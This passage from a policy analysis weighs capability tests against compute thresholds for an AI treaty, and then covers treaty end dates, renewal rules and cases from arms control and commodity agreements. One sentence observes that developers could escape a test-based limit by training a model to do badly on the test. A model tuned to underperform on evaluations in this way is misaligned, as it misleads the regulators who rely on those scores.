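Instead of setting a limit in FLOP, drafters could restrict any model that reaches a stated level of capability. If the treaty defined that level by a test score, better algorithms would not loosen the restriction, because it would cover any model that scored above the threshold, however little compute the developer had used. However, tests quickly stop being useful for distinguishing between models.

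FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. That December, Ho and colleagues still ranked it among the hardest benchmarks. They estimated that the hardest of these were well beyond existing models, though they suspected their estimates were too high. In September 2026, 14 months after the tier appeared, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

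ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special training, went out of date faster. The best model scored about 0.5% at its release in March 2026. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 5 raised the record roughly fourfold in July, to 30%. In early September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working memory. A treaty that restricted models scoring above 80% would have covered Astra only if the test was run with OpenAI's tools.

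A capability definition based on a test becomes too broad once the test is saturated. A treaty signed in July 2025 that restricted any model able to solve half of the Tier 4 problems would have covered only systems more capable than any then in existence. As efficiency improved, the restriction would have begun to cover cheaper and more ordinary models, and the scores would no longer have shown which models were the most dangerous. Developers could also evade the restriction by training a model to do badly on the test.

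Combining many tests, as Ho and colleagues do, gives a scale that lasts longer because new tests can replace saturated ones. But each replacement can shift the scores, so the parties would have to agree on who maintains the scale. The scale also reduces capability to one number, and a model with an average score could still be unusually good at something dangerous, such as finding security flaws.

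### When a limit becomes too strict

A compute limit can also outlast the danger that justified it. If researchers learn to make more capable models safe, or societies become better protected against misuse, a limit that was sensible at signing will forbid useful systems for little benefit. Finke expects the parties to respond by raising the limit in gradual steps.

Whether the compute limit should rise depends on whether safety methods improve faster than training algorithms. Suppose that each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of g, and better safety methods let governments accept models that would have needed h times more compute at the start of the agreement. The limit should then change by a factor of h / g each year. If h is 2 and g is 3, it should fall by a third each year even though safety is improving. If h is 6 and g is still 3, it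 should double each year. Nobody has measured h, and safety research may advance in jumps, so negotiators can't set the right path in advance.

This also means that a limit loosens if it is left unchanged. After five years, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would permit models that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start if g is 3, and nearly 7,800 times as much if g is 6. Raising the limit because safety has improved would loosen it further. To hold capability steady with g at 6, parties would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²² operations within two years, and inspectors would have to monitor much smaller projects.

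### How often a limit would need revision

To keep a limit from loosening more than twofold between revisions, parties would have to revise it about every eight months if g is 3, five months if g is 6 and two months if g is 60. They could revise it less often if they set the initial limit low enough to leave a margin. The MIRI draft's three-year interval would require a 27-fold margin if g is 3 and a 216-fold margin if g is 6, which would make the limit far stricter than necessary at the start.

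Late revision is especially harmful when the limit is too loose, because lowering it does not remove a dangerous model that a developer has already trained. Barnett points out that the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, so anyone who holds one can copy it easily, and other states could not confirm that every copy was gone. If the limit is too strict, the parties lose some months of benefits and can then raise it.

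On most of the central estimates, a compute limit loosens tenfold in one to two and a half years, and it may do so in months where developers are catching up with existing models. The two capability tests lasted about six and fourteen months. At that pace, the parties would need to revise their numbers at least once a year. A five-year term would end much too late to prompt these revisions, while a one-year term would put the inspections and every other obligation at risk each time a number needed changing. The case for expiry therefore needs a reason other than the ageing of the limits.

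## Why states put end dates in treaties

Political scientists explain end dates as a kind of insurance. States that sign a treaty often cannot tell which of them will gain most from it. An end date protects a state that guessed wrong, because it can insist on new terms when the treaty runs out. This would be a reason for expiry even if a treaty's numbers never became outdated. Barbara Koremenos set out the theory in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) and has since tested it on a large sample of treaties.

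### How states learn what a treaty is worth

In Koremenos's model, two states can reach an agreement that produces a total gain of g. They know the size of g and set its expected division, with m for state 1 and the rest for state 2. In practice the division differs from the plan by an amount e, which neither state can know in advance and which stays the same as long as the agreement lasts. Each state's results also rise and fall for unrelated reasons, which the model calls u. In any one period, the states therefore receive the following on top of what they would normally expect without an agreement:

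- State 1: m + e + u₁
- State 2: g − (m + e) + u₂

The states see only these totals and have to work out e from them. In Koremenos's example, two states expect equal profits from a joint research venture. If the first state's economy then does $50 billion better than expected, its government cannot tell how much of the gain came from the venture and how much from a good harvest. After several years, good and bad harvests average out, and the venture's effect becomes clearer.

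The states can sign one agreement for two periods, or sign for one period and then renegotiate. If they renegotiate, they use what they learned during the first period to restore the division they originally intended. Renegotiating and breaking an agreement early both have downsides.

The model predicts that a fixed term is more attractive when the division of gains could differ more from the plan. It is less attractive when unrelated changes in u are noisier, because the states will have learned less by the time they renegotiate. In a version with many periods, more noise leads the states to choose a longer first term.

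These results depend on states disliking risk. A state that cared only about its average result would never take on the burden of renegotiating. If renegotiating were no burden, states would do it whenever they learned something, and if breaking an agreement had no consequences, they would break it instead of scheduling an end date. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) derives similar predictions from a second model, in which finite terms become more likely as uncertainty and risk aversion grow, and less likely as such terms become more burdensome to use.

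### A worked example

The numbers below come from Koremenos's simulation, with the noise left out. Each state would have 20 without an agreement. The agreement adds 8, which the states expect to share equally, so each expects 24. However, the division may turn out to be 6 and 2, and each state is equally likely to get the 6. Renegotiating takes 0.5 from each state, and breaking the agreement takes 1 from the state that breaks it. The table shows what each state has in the second year.

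| Agreement | Favoured state | Other state |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, and both comply | 26 | 22 |
| Two years, but the other state breaks it and they negotiate a new one | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| One year, then a planned renegotiation | 23.5 | 23.5 |

If both states were sure to comply, they would prefer the two-year agreement. Koremenos assumes states dislike risk only mildly, so each would value an even chance of 26 or 22 about as highly as a guaranteed 23.94, which is more than the 23.5 it would get by renegotiating.

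But the state left with 22 can get 22.5 by breaking the agreement. Each state therefore expects an average of 23 from a two-year agreement and 23.5 from a one-year agreement, so the one-year agreement is better. Its advantage comes almost entirely from replacing a breach with a planned negotiation. If the division could differ from the plan by only 1, the less favoured state would get 23 and have no reason to break the agreement, and the two-year agreement would be better for both.

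The example also shows why the states need an end date and can't just agree to meet after a year. When a fixed-term agreement ends, the less favoured state can refuse to renew it, which would leave the favoured state with 20. The favoured state therefore has a reason to accept an equal division again. If the old agreement stayed in force during the talks, the favoured state could refuse any change and keep its 26.

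An end date helps when one state benefits from the existing terms and would otherwise refuse to reopen them. This is a better argument for expiry than the fact that compute limits become outdated, because two states that both want a lower limit can agree on one at any time.

### Uncertainty that does not go away

The model deals with uncertainty that states can resolve once. After they learn e and correct the division, they no longer need an end date, so the second agreement can be permanent.

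Koremenos treats repeated shocks as a different problem. Economic conditions keep changing, so states cannot learn once and for all how an economic agreement divides its gains. A few states may then sign a series of short agreements, as the finance ministers of the five largest Western economies did. When there are many parties, repeated negotiation becomes too burdensome, so they may set up an institution with the power to adjust the terms, such as the International Monetary Fund.

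An AI agreement would involve both kinds of uncertainty. The parties could learn within a few years whether inspections work and how much they expose commercial or military secrets. But better algorithms would keep changing the effect of a compute threshold, so renegotiating it once would not be enough. On Koremenos's reasoning, an end date suits the inspections better than the threshold, which needs either frequent new agreements or a body that can change the number.

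### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case of learning

Koremenos applies the model to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty with no end date. West Germany, Italy and other states without nuclear weapons objected because they could not foresee how the treaty would affect them. They did not know whether the nuclear powers would disarm, whether inspections would disrupt their civilian nuclear industries, or which of their neighbours would join. The Swiss government thought it hardly possible to accept a permanent commitment in a field developing so quickly and unpredictably.

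The possible losses were also unequal. Koremenos argues that, at worst, the nuclear powers would discover that their weapons were useless. A state that gave up the option of building them might find itself surrounded by states that had them. This can explain why the two groups wanted different durations even if they expected similar benefits on average.

By the time the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, much of this uncertainty had gone. Almost every state had joined, and trade in civilian nuclear technology had continued under inspection. This supports the idea that states can use a first term to learn. The evidence is weaker on disarmament, where the parties still disagreed about what the nuclear powers were obliged to do. Koremenos also accepts that one case cannot test the prediction that greater uncertainty leads to more fixed terms, because testing it requires comparing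 treaties.

### What the sample of treaties shows

Koremenos drew a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, where UN members have to register them. The version in her 2016 book contains 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, according to its opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*. More than 80% of the economic agreements have a finite duration, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

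Koremenos had one group of coders record the clauses in each agreement and a separate group judge what problems the parties had been trying to solve, so that knowing an agreement's clauses would not influence anyone's view of its purpose. In an earlier analysis of 145 agreements, the second group found uncertainty about the consequences of cooperation in 66% of them and a strong incentive to cheat in only 27%. In a 1974 agreement from the sample, Denmark and Sweden promised to reduce pollution in the strait between them without knowing how much the strait could absorb before the damage became permanent.

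In the 2005 article, Koremenos tested the predictions about uncertainty, risk and cost on a random sample of agreements covering all four subjects, and reported strong support for them. This is good evidence that states choose end dates deliberately, but weaker evidence for the book's further claim that states need a finite term to reach an agreement at all when uncertainty is high. The sample contains only agreements that took effect, so it cannot show how many negotiations failed because a state insisted on a permanent treaty.

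The counting method also raises the share of fixed-term agreements. An extended agreement counts once, but a renegotiated replacement counts as a new agreement, so five successive five-year treaties could count five times and a permanent treaty on the same subject only once. The shares describe how often states sign agreements with end dates, and would probably be lower among agreements in force on a given day. They also do not show how many fixed-term agreements continue automatically unless a party objects.

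The economic agreements cover money, investment, finance and farm commodities, which are very different from a limit on a rival's most powerful technology. The security agreements are closer, but they differ from one another. Koremenos reports that international organisations help monitor 63% of the disarmament agreements in the sample and less than a quarter of the other security agreements.

Some of the best-known arms control treaties have end dates and others do not. Washington and Moscow put end dates on their limits on long-range offensive weapons, from the five-year Interim Agreement of 1972 to New START. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, and the conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons have none either. A compute threshold that both sides expect to adjust resembles the limits on offensive weapons, while the halt that MIRI proposes is closer to the bans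 on biological and chemical weapons.

### Existing agreements between the parties

Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam argue in *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* that an agreement's duration depends on the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate, not just on the problem they are negotiating over. They find that this setting significantly influences whether an agreement has an end date.

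States learn about each other from earlier agreements as well as from the new one. Two governments that have carried out inspections together for twenty years each know how the other handles a disputed finding. They may also have courts or committees that can settle disagreements. Two governments without that experience could face the same technical uncertainty but have more to gain from a trial period.

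China and the United States belong to several of the same arms control treaties, but they have never had a treaty between them that limits their nuclear forces. Their negotiators would have little shared experience of intrusive inspections. Washington and Moscow had been inspecting each other's nuclear forces since the late 1980s, so a comparison with New START may make a long treaty term look easier than it would be for China and the United States.

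### Investment held back before a negotiation

Economists have found a drawback of short terms that Koremenos's model leaves out. The prospect of renegotiation can discourage states from investing in adapting to the agreement. Her model omits this investment because it assumes that states only wait and learn during the first term.

Bård Harstad's *Climate Contracts* (2012) models countries that pollute and invest in clean technology. Suppose a country can spend 10 on technology that will lower its cost of cutting emissions by 16. If an agreement is about to end, the other countries will see that this country can now cut emissions more cheaply and will ask it to cut more. If they capture half of the saving, the country keeps only 8 and loses 2 on the investment. Economists call this a *hold-up problem*. Harstad shows that it can be severe enough to make a short agreement worse than none.

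In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2016), Marco Battaglini and Harstad found that the same problem can encourage countries to join. When many countries take part, they sign a long agreement and can invest without fear of an early renegotiation. If a country stays out, the others have reason to sign only a short agreement and wait for it to join. They then invest less in cleaner technology, and the outsider loses the benefit of that investment. To avoid this loss, the outsider may join at the start, even though it could otherwise have benefited from the others' efforts without contributing.

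An AI agreement would need states to make comparable investments in inspection equipment, safety research and ways to get more economic value from permitted models. Other parties could not easily check how hard a state was trying, so the treaty could not just require the right amount of effort. A state that made restraint easier for itself might face demands for a stricter limit at the next renewal, while a state that had done little could plead hardship.

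Other investments would improve a state's position if the talks failed. A government that expects an agreement to end in two years has reason to build chip factories and data centres, both to prepare for the end date and to gain leverage in the talks before it. In the climate models, one country's investment in clean technology benefits everyone because it reduces pollution. Extra capacity to train large AI models would instead make the other parties less secure. A short term could therefore do more damage to an AI agreement than to a climate one, and cooperation might begin to break down well before the deadline.

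Countries may also have less incentive to join an AI agreement than a climate agreement. A country outside a climate agreement still suffers from a warmer climate if the members invest too little. A country outside an AI agreement might welcome a short one, because it would gain ground while the members held back and could hope that they would soon abandon the agreement.

### Governments that expect to be replaced

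Elections can change a state's aims during a treaty, but these models treat each state as a single actor with constant aims. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, model negotiations in which one of the two governments may lose office. Its successor may not honour what it signed, and they cite the Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as recent examples. The agreement reached before the election becomes the starting point for any later talks, and a possible change of government can help or hinder a deal.

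It can do both because each side compares the present government with the one that might follow. If China expected the next US president to be more hostile to an agreement, it might settle quickly and accept less, hoping that a working treaty would be harder to abandon. If it expected a friendlier president, it could wait. A US president who feared a successor's views might likewise offer more to get a treaty in place before leaving office.

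The assumption that only one side faces an election fits the United States and China well. An end date would then matter because of who is in office when it arrives. US presidents serve four-year terms, so a five-year agreement would always expire in a later term than the one in which it began. If it took effect in 2027, it would end in 2032, a presidential election year. If continuing it required a positive decision, a president who had not negotiated it would have to defend it during a campaign. Under indefinite duration, an opponent of the treaty would have to take the political risk of withdrawing from it.

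A short term can help a government that worries about binding its successor. Legislators who distrust the current president may accept a five-year treaty but reject a permanent one. Negotiators would have to weigh these extra votes for ratification against the risk that the treaty won't be renewed when its first term ends.

### How well an AI agreement fits the theory

Uncertainty about who would benefit from an AI agreement is high. A compute threshold would most constrain whichever state could otherwise carry out the largest training runs, and it might favour a state with better algorithms or data. Neither China nor the United States can be sure how large these advantages will be. On this point alone, the theory supports a fixed term.

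The noise would also be high, meaning that the parties would struggle to separate the treaty's effects from other causes, and this favours a long term. Suppose that five years pass without a disaster caused by AI. The treaty may have prevented one, or the models it prohibited may have been less dangerous than people feared. The parties might need many years to tell these explanations apart, and by then the treaty's effects would have changed, because better algorithms would allow more capable models under the same threshold.

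#### Rivalry over relative power

Koremenos assumes that the states' bargaining power stays the same between the first negotiation and the second. Koremenos defends this assumption partly by arguing that many agreements have small stakes compared with a national economy, and that states with many agreements will win on some and lose on others. Neither argument is convincing for an agreement about a technology that could change the military and economic balance between the parties.

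If the treaty makes one state stronger, that state can demand a larger share when the term ends. In the worked example, a favoured state powerful enough to keep its share of 6 would end up with 25.5 after renegotiation and the other state with 21.5. Both would have spent resources on a negotiation that left the shares unchanged. Koremenos accepts that changes in bargaining power would lead states to choose the longer agreement more often.

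However, rivalry also makes states less willing to accept a long agreement. An uneven division of gains hurts a state more if it cares about its position relative to a rival than if it cares only about its own results. Koremenos notes that states would therefore plan to renegotiate in more cases. The two effects oppose each other, and which is stronger depends on how quickly power shifts. A state could use an early end date to correct a small imbalance, but if the end date is later, its rival might by then be too strong to need a deal.

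#### Harm that renegotiation cannot undo

In Koremenos's model, states that fail to renegotiate lose the gains from cooperation but end up no worse off than if they had never had an agreement. But if an AI treaty lapsed, it could do lasting harm, because a new treaty would not remove a dangerous model trained between the two.

The worked example can include this risk. Let q be the probability that a renegotiation fails, and let L be the loss to each state if it does, so the expected loss is about qL. A planned renegotiation is now worth 23.5 − qL. The state that would have broken the two-year agreement faces the same risk, because it would also have to negotiate a new one. It would get 22.5 − qL by breaking the agreement and 22 by complying. Once qL is greater than 0.5, it will comply, and the longer agreement becomes better than the fixed term.

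If each state lost 20 from failure, the amount it would have had without any agreement, a 2.5% chance of failure would be enough to reverse the result. These figures are illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to larger ones. When failure would be catastrophic, even a small chance of it can outweigh the benefit of being able to correct an unfair division.

The calculation also requires both states to believe in the danger. Koremenos assumes that the parties start with the same beliefs, but governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be. A state that considered the loss small would break a long agreement as readily as before, or let a short one expire, and the more worried state would bear much of the risk. Two governments that agree the danger is great least need an end date to hold them to the treaty, because neither wants it to fail.

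An AI agreement could produce unequal losses like those Koremenos found in the nuclear case, but with the roles reversed. In the 1960s, the states that most wanted an end date were those without nuclear weapons, and most of them could have left without destroying the treaty. Under an AI agreement, the leading state might give up the most by accepting a limit, and might insist on an end date for that reason. The other states would then be giving a way out to the state whose departure could harm them most.

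## Rules for extending a treaty: unanimity, majority and automatic continuation

A leading state can use an end date to escape an AI agreement only if it can stop the other parties from extending it. That depends on how many states must vote for an extension and on what happens if too few do.

### Counting refusals

If a treaty has n parties and an extension needs q votes, n − q + 1 refusals end the treaty, because fewer than q parties are left to vote for the extension. Finke assumes an agreement with 33 parties: China and the 32 members of NATO. Twelve refusals end this agreement if an extension needs two-thirds of the parties, or 22 votes, while a single refusal ends it if an extension needs all 33.

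Drafters can also reverse the default, so that the treaty continues unless q parties vote to end it. With the same q, twelve states that could have blocked an extension can instead block termination, which keeps the treaty in force.

| Rule, with 33 parties | Who must act by the deadline | Parties that can end it | Parties that can keep it alive | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends unless all extend it | All 33, to extend | 1 | 33 | Ends |
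| Ends unless two-thirds extend it | 22, to extend | 12 | 22 | Ends |
| Ends unless a simple majority extends it | 17, to extend | 17 | 17 | Ends |
| Continues unless any party objects | 1, to end it | 1 | 33 | Continues |
| Continues unless two-thirds end it | 22, to end it | 22 | 12 | Continues |
| Continues unless all end it | All 33, to end it | 33 | 1 | Continues |

Under a simple majority rule, 17 states can decide whether the treaty continues, whatever the default is, so the default matters only if some states abstain or the vote never takes place. The default matters much more when a decision needs more votes. Under unanimity, any one state can end a treaty that expires by default, or preserve one that continues by default.

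These figures treat an abstention as a refusal to act. If the treaty counts only the votes cast and 12 of the 33 parties abstain, 14 of the other 21 can extend it and eight can block the extension. The drafters need to specify whether the treaty requires two-thirds of all parties or of the votes cast.

A treaty that continues only if its parties decide to extend it can also lapse even if they all want to keep it. Suppose each government has a 1% chance of missing the deadline because of an election or a slow parliament, and that these chances are independent. If all parties must extend, a treaty between two states has a 2% chance of lapsing by accident, and a treaty among 33 has a 28% chance. A two-thirds rule would make an accidental lapse of the larger treaty very unlikely. Automatic continuation removes the risk, although a state that meant to leave could then miss the deadline for withdrawing.

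Finke adds that outside groups could coordinate their pressure on governments around an end date. An AI company that wanted the limit to lapse would have to persuade only one of the 33 governments if extension required unanimity, but 12 if it required a two-thirds majority.

### Extension by mutual agreement

Article XVII of the *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* set a term of 15 years and required the parties to meet at least a year before it ended to consider an extension. They could extend the treaty by five years at a time, as often as they agreed to. They did not have to reach agreement, so either government could refuse at the meeting and let the treaty expire.

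The United States and the Soviet Union wrote this clause for two parties. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined the treaty alongside Russia. An extension "if the Parties so decide" would then presumably have needed the agreement of all five governments, instead of two, even though the wording had not changed.

New START had a looser procedure for extending its ten-year term. Article XIV set no deadline for a meeting, and the parties had to consider an extension only if one of them raised it. They extended the treaty in February 2021 for the full five years the article allowed, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and it expired in February 2026.

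Requiring mutual agreement also gives the less willing state most of the control over the length of an extension. If one party wants five more years and the other will accept only one, the first has to choose between one year and none. A party to an AI agreement could accept only short extensions and demand a new concession each time.

### Continuation until a party gives notice

Under Article XXIII, the Washington Naval Treaty would continue automatically after its minimum term ended on 31 December 1936 unless a party gave two years' notice. Notice from any one party would end the treaty for all five naval powers, including those that wanted to keep it.

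Time magazine reported that the world had long expected the notice Japan gave in December 1934. The United States, Britain, France and Italy could not vote to overrule Japan or to keep the treaty in force among themselves. To preserve any of the limits, they would have had to negotiate a new treaty.

One state could therefore end the Washington treaty, just as either party could end New START by refusing to extend it. However, Japan had to reveal its decision two years before it was free of the limits, whereas a party to New START could wait until the final day. Article XXIII of the Washington treaty also required the powers to hold a conference within a year of the notice. Two years' notice would help the weaker parties to an AI agreement, although the departing state could use that time to prepare.

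Automatic continuation can work in two ways. The Washington treaty would have continued after 1936 until a party gave two years' notice. An AI agreement could instead start a new five-year term whenever no party objects by a deadline. This binds the parties more firmly between deadlines, but a government that missed one would be committed for five more years. A cautious government might therefore object every time and then negotiate. Drafters could reduce the harm from routine objections by letting a party withdraw its objection before the term ends.

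### Extension by a qualified vote

Commodity trade agreements often let a large majority extend the treaty. The *International Coffee Agreement 2007* (2007) has a term of ten years, which a council of all its members can extend by up to eight years in total. If the council can't reach consensus, an extension needs 70% of the exporting countries' votes and 70% of the importing countries' votes, counted separately. Opposition from just over 30% of the votes in either group can therefore block it.

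The *International Cocoa Agreement 2010* (2010) also has a ten-year term, but its council can extend it only twice, by up to two years each time. Each extension requires two-thirds of the votes cast in each group, and abstentions do not count. In July 2021 the council moved the end date from 30 September 2022 to 30 September 2024, according to ConfectioneryNews' *ICC extends International Cocoa Agreement until 2024* (2021).

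States can also block a decision by staying away. The coffee council requires members holding at least two-thirds of the votes in each group to be present, so a member with more than a third of its group's votes could prevent a vote by not attending. After two postponements, the council defers the matter to its next session, which may come after the treaty has expired. The cocoa agreement reduces this risk by lowering the attendance requirement to a simple majority of the votes in each group from the second day. An AI agreement that expires unless members vote to extend it would need similar protection.

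In 2022 the members of both organisations adopted texts under which an agreement continues by default instead of expiring. The International Coffee Organization's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2022) has no end date and stays in force until the council terminates it. A member with more than 30% of its group's votes could let the 2007 agreement expire by blocking an extension, but under the 2022 text the same member could keep the agreement in force by blocking its termination.

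The amended cocoa agreement, published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, likewise runs indefinitely unless the council ends it. The International Cocoa Organization wanted "more stability and sustainability", as it explained in *The International Cocoa Council adopts the Amended International Cocoa Agreement, 2010* (2022). Its members risked little by dropping the end date because they had decades of experience with one another and could leave on 90 days' notice, but rivals signing their first agreement on AI would risk much more.

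### When there are only two parties

In a treaty between only China and the United States, a majority vote is the same as unanimity, because more than half of two is two. The two governments could therefore choose only what happens to the treaty if they disagree or take no decision.

| Rule | Neither state acts | One state wants to stop and the other wants to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ends unless both extend | Ends | Ends, and the state that wants to stop can stay silent |
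| Continues unless either objects | Continues | Ends if the state that wants to stop objects in time |
| Continues unless both end it | Continues | Continues, and the state that wants to stop must withdraw or breach it |

Each state has the same power to end a treaty whether the rule is "ends unless both extend" or "continues unless either objects". Under the second rule, however, a state that wants to end the treaty has to object openly and by a deadline. That requirement could save an agreement that a US president disliked but did not want the blame for ending, or one that neither government found time to discuss. It would do little to stop a president determined to leave, who would only need to send a letter.

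"Continues unless both end it" gives each state a veto on termination. A state that expected to lead in AI would probably refuse this rule unless it could also withdraw. But with a withdrawal clause, the rule works much like "continues unless either objects", except that a state can leave at any time, not only at the end of a term.

Drafters could also let either state extend the treaty alone. Each state would then have the same power to keep the treaty in force as under a rule that it continues unless both states end it, but would have to act before each deadline.

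If China and the United States gave a third vote to an outside body, that body and one of the two states could form a majority and bind the other. Neither government is likely to accept this for a technology it considers vital to its security, and the outvoted state could still leave if the treaty had a withdrawal clause.

### What an outvoted leading state can do

In a larger agreement, a majority could extend the treaty even if the leading AI state objected. If the United States voted no in the 33-party agreement and the other 32 parties voted yes, the treaty would continue under a two-thirds rule, but the United States might not remain bound by it.

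The councils under the *International Coffee Agreement 2007* and the *International Cocoa Agreement 2010* can extend those treaties. A member that does not accept an extension can say so in writing before it begins, and it then ceases to be a party on the day the extension starts.

If an AI agreement copied this clause, the United States' obligations would end on the original end date, just as if it had vetoed the extension. The other 32 states would still be bound to one another and keep their inspectors, and the United States could rejoin later without negotiating a new treaty. However, those 32 states would be limiting their own training runs while the United States, the leader in AI, trained larger models.

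The cocoa agreement partly addresses this problem. To enter into force, it normally needs members that account for at least 80% of listed exports and 60% of listed imports. If a withdrawal takes membership below those levels, the council must hold a special session to decide what to do. An AI agreement could require a similar session if its remaining members held less than a stated share of the world's advanced chips. The members might then agree to raise the limit or end the treaty.

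Drafters could instead give dissenters no right to leave when an extension begins. An outvoted United States would then have to use the ordinary withdrawal clause. After giving notice, it would stay bound for four months on Finke's terms, or for twelve months under the MIRI draft, which would also require it to give up its chips. If the notice period began on the original end date, a successful vote would keep the United States bound for that period and perhaps no longer. Without a withdrawal clause, the vote would bind the United States for the whole extension, but a state that foresaw this might refuse to sign.

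China would have its own objection to a simple count of states. If the 32 NATO members voted together, they could extend the agreement or refuse to extend it whatever China wanted. An agreement with this membership would probably need weighted votes or a rule requiring China's consent.

### Weighted votes and named states

Under the *International Coffee Agreement 2007*, exporting countries share 1,000 votes and importing countries share another 1,000. Each member gets five votes, and the rest depend on how much coffee it traded over the previous four years. No member may hold two-thirds or more of its group's votes. When every member votes, therefore, no country alone can reach the 70% needed for an extension, but a country with more than 30% can block one.

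The *International Cocoa Agreement 2010* has a lower cap of 400 votes out of 1,000, which is still above the third needed to block a decision. Based on the average trade for 2005 to 2008 listed in its annex, Côte d'Ivoire accounted for nearly half of exports among the countries that were members in 2009, enough to reach the cap and block an extension alone. The European Union could also block one, because it was exempt from the cap and accounted for about 82% of the importing members' trade. The drafters would have had to set the cap at 333 votes to prevent any single state from blocking an extension under a two-thirds rule.

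Weighting votes by computing capacity would have a similar effect in an AI agreement. Suppose one state has 50% of the votes, another has 20%, and six others have 5% each. If an extension needs two-thirds of the votes, the largest state can end the treaty alone, while the second-largest needs the support of three smaller states. If the treaty instead continues unless two-thirds vote to end it, the largest state can keep it in force alone. If the agreement recalculated votes every year, as the coffee council does, a state could also gain influence by building more of the data centres that worry its rivals.

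A simpler method is to name the states whose consent is necessary. If an extension needed the consent of both China and the United States, either could end the treaty by refusing, even if the other 32 parties all supported an extension. Finke suggests that the consent of a named group could be sufficient, which would take the veto away from every state outside the group. Drafters could combine the two rules, so that China and the United States must both agree and their agreement extends the treaty for everyone, as if it were a two-party treaty.

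### Domestic approval

A government may also need its legislature's approval to extend a treaty. The US Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, and both houses of the Russian parliament approved it the following month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). For the 2021 extension, President Joe Biden did not need the Senate's approval, but Russian law required President Vladimir Putin to obtain parliament's consent, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*.

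The text of New START helps to explain why the Senate did not vote on its extension. Amendments had to go through the same ratification procedures as the treaty itself, but the parties only had to "decide" to extend it. When the Senate approved the treaty in 2010, it also accepted that the treaty could be extended by up to five years. A further extension after 2026 would have exceeded that limit and would probably have needed an amendment, with a new Senate vote.

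Putin submitted the extension bill to parliament on 26 January 2021, with the treaty due to expire the following week, The Moscow Times (2021) reported. Russian officials had warned that the process could take weeks, but according to Army Technology, Putin signed the bill on 29 January. A parliament less willing to follow the president could have let the treaty expire just by taking longer.

If an agreement ends unless both parties extend it, each legislature that must approve the extension could veto it. If every extension of a US-China agreement needed two-thirds of the Senate, 34 of the 100 senators could end the agreement. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, but it is unlikely to reject one that the country's leaders support, so the risk of a legislative veto would come mainly from the US Senate.

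Under "continues unless either objects", a divided Senate would leave the treaty in force. A president could probably still end it by objecting without a Senate vote, just as George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without one. Under "continues unless both end it", neither the Senate nor a president could end the treaty without China's agreement, unless the United States had a right to withdraw. Senators first voting on the treaty might reasonably treat either rule as a permanent commitment.

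Extending a treaty by qualified vote can avoid repeated ratification. The cocoa council, for example, could extend its agreement by its own decision, and a country whose parliament objected could then leave. Changing the agreement to indefinite duration was much harder, because three-quarters of the members in each group, holding 85% of the group's votes, had to accept the amendment through their own procedures. The cocoa council adopted the amendment in September 2022, but the European Union was still considering whether to approve it three years later, when the European Commission submitted its *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Even with both permitted extensions, the original agreement could have lasted only until 30 September 2026.

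Negotiators of an AI agreement could ask legislatures to approve several extensions in advance. For example, the Senate could approve a five-year treaty that allows up to three extensions of two years each. One Senate vote would then cover up to 11 years, but senators who would have accepted a five-year limit might reject a treaty that could last 11.

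## The 1995 decision to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely

In 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide, by majority, how long it would stay in force. The treaty accepts five states as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and bars every other party from acquiring nuclear weapons. The five promise in the treaty to negotiate on disarmament. Many of the other parties thought the five had done too little, and the end of the first 25 years gave them a chance to ask for more. After almost four weeks of talks, the parties made the treaty permanent without a vote. Diplomats and scholars still disagree about whether the states without nuclear weapons used that chance well.

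### A compromise over duration

The first US and Soviet drafts, from 1965, had no end date. In October 1967 Italy proposed a term of unspecified length that would renew automatically for equal periods for any government that had not given six months' notice of leaving. Thomas Graham, in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989), thinks this would have met two opposing concerns. A government could have left at the end of a term without claiming that its supreme interests were in danger, and the treaty would have survived without new negotiations. He thinks an end date without automatic renewal would have been riskier, because states that expected the ban to lapse would have felt pressure to be ready to obtain nuclear weapons straight afterwards.

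Switzerland preferred a fixed term, with a conference at the end to decide on renewal. Its government argued that states without nuclear weapons could not commit themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. In January 1968 the US and Soviet co-chairmen of the negotiations offered a compromise, which became Article X.2. Twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, a conference would decide, by a majority of all the parties, whether it should continue indefinitely or "be extended for an additional fixed period or periods". The co-chairmen had replaced the automatic renewal Italy had proposed with a conference, but they did not specify what would happen if the conference could not reach a decision.

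### If the conference could not decide

Governments later filled this gap in different ways. In 1988 Rajiv Gandhi, the prime minister of India, told the United Nations that the treaty would expire in 1995. India had never joined the treaty, but Nigeria, which had, took the same view.

Graham was then general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency but wrote in a personal capacity. He argued that the conference could decide only how much longer the treaty would last, because Article X.2 did not include the option of ending it. Egypt's negotiator had accepted the clause in 1968 on condition that it could not make the treaty end after 25 years. Graham concluded that if the conference reached no decision, the treaty would continue until a majority agreed otherwise.

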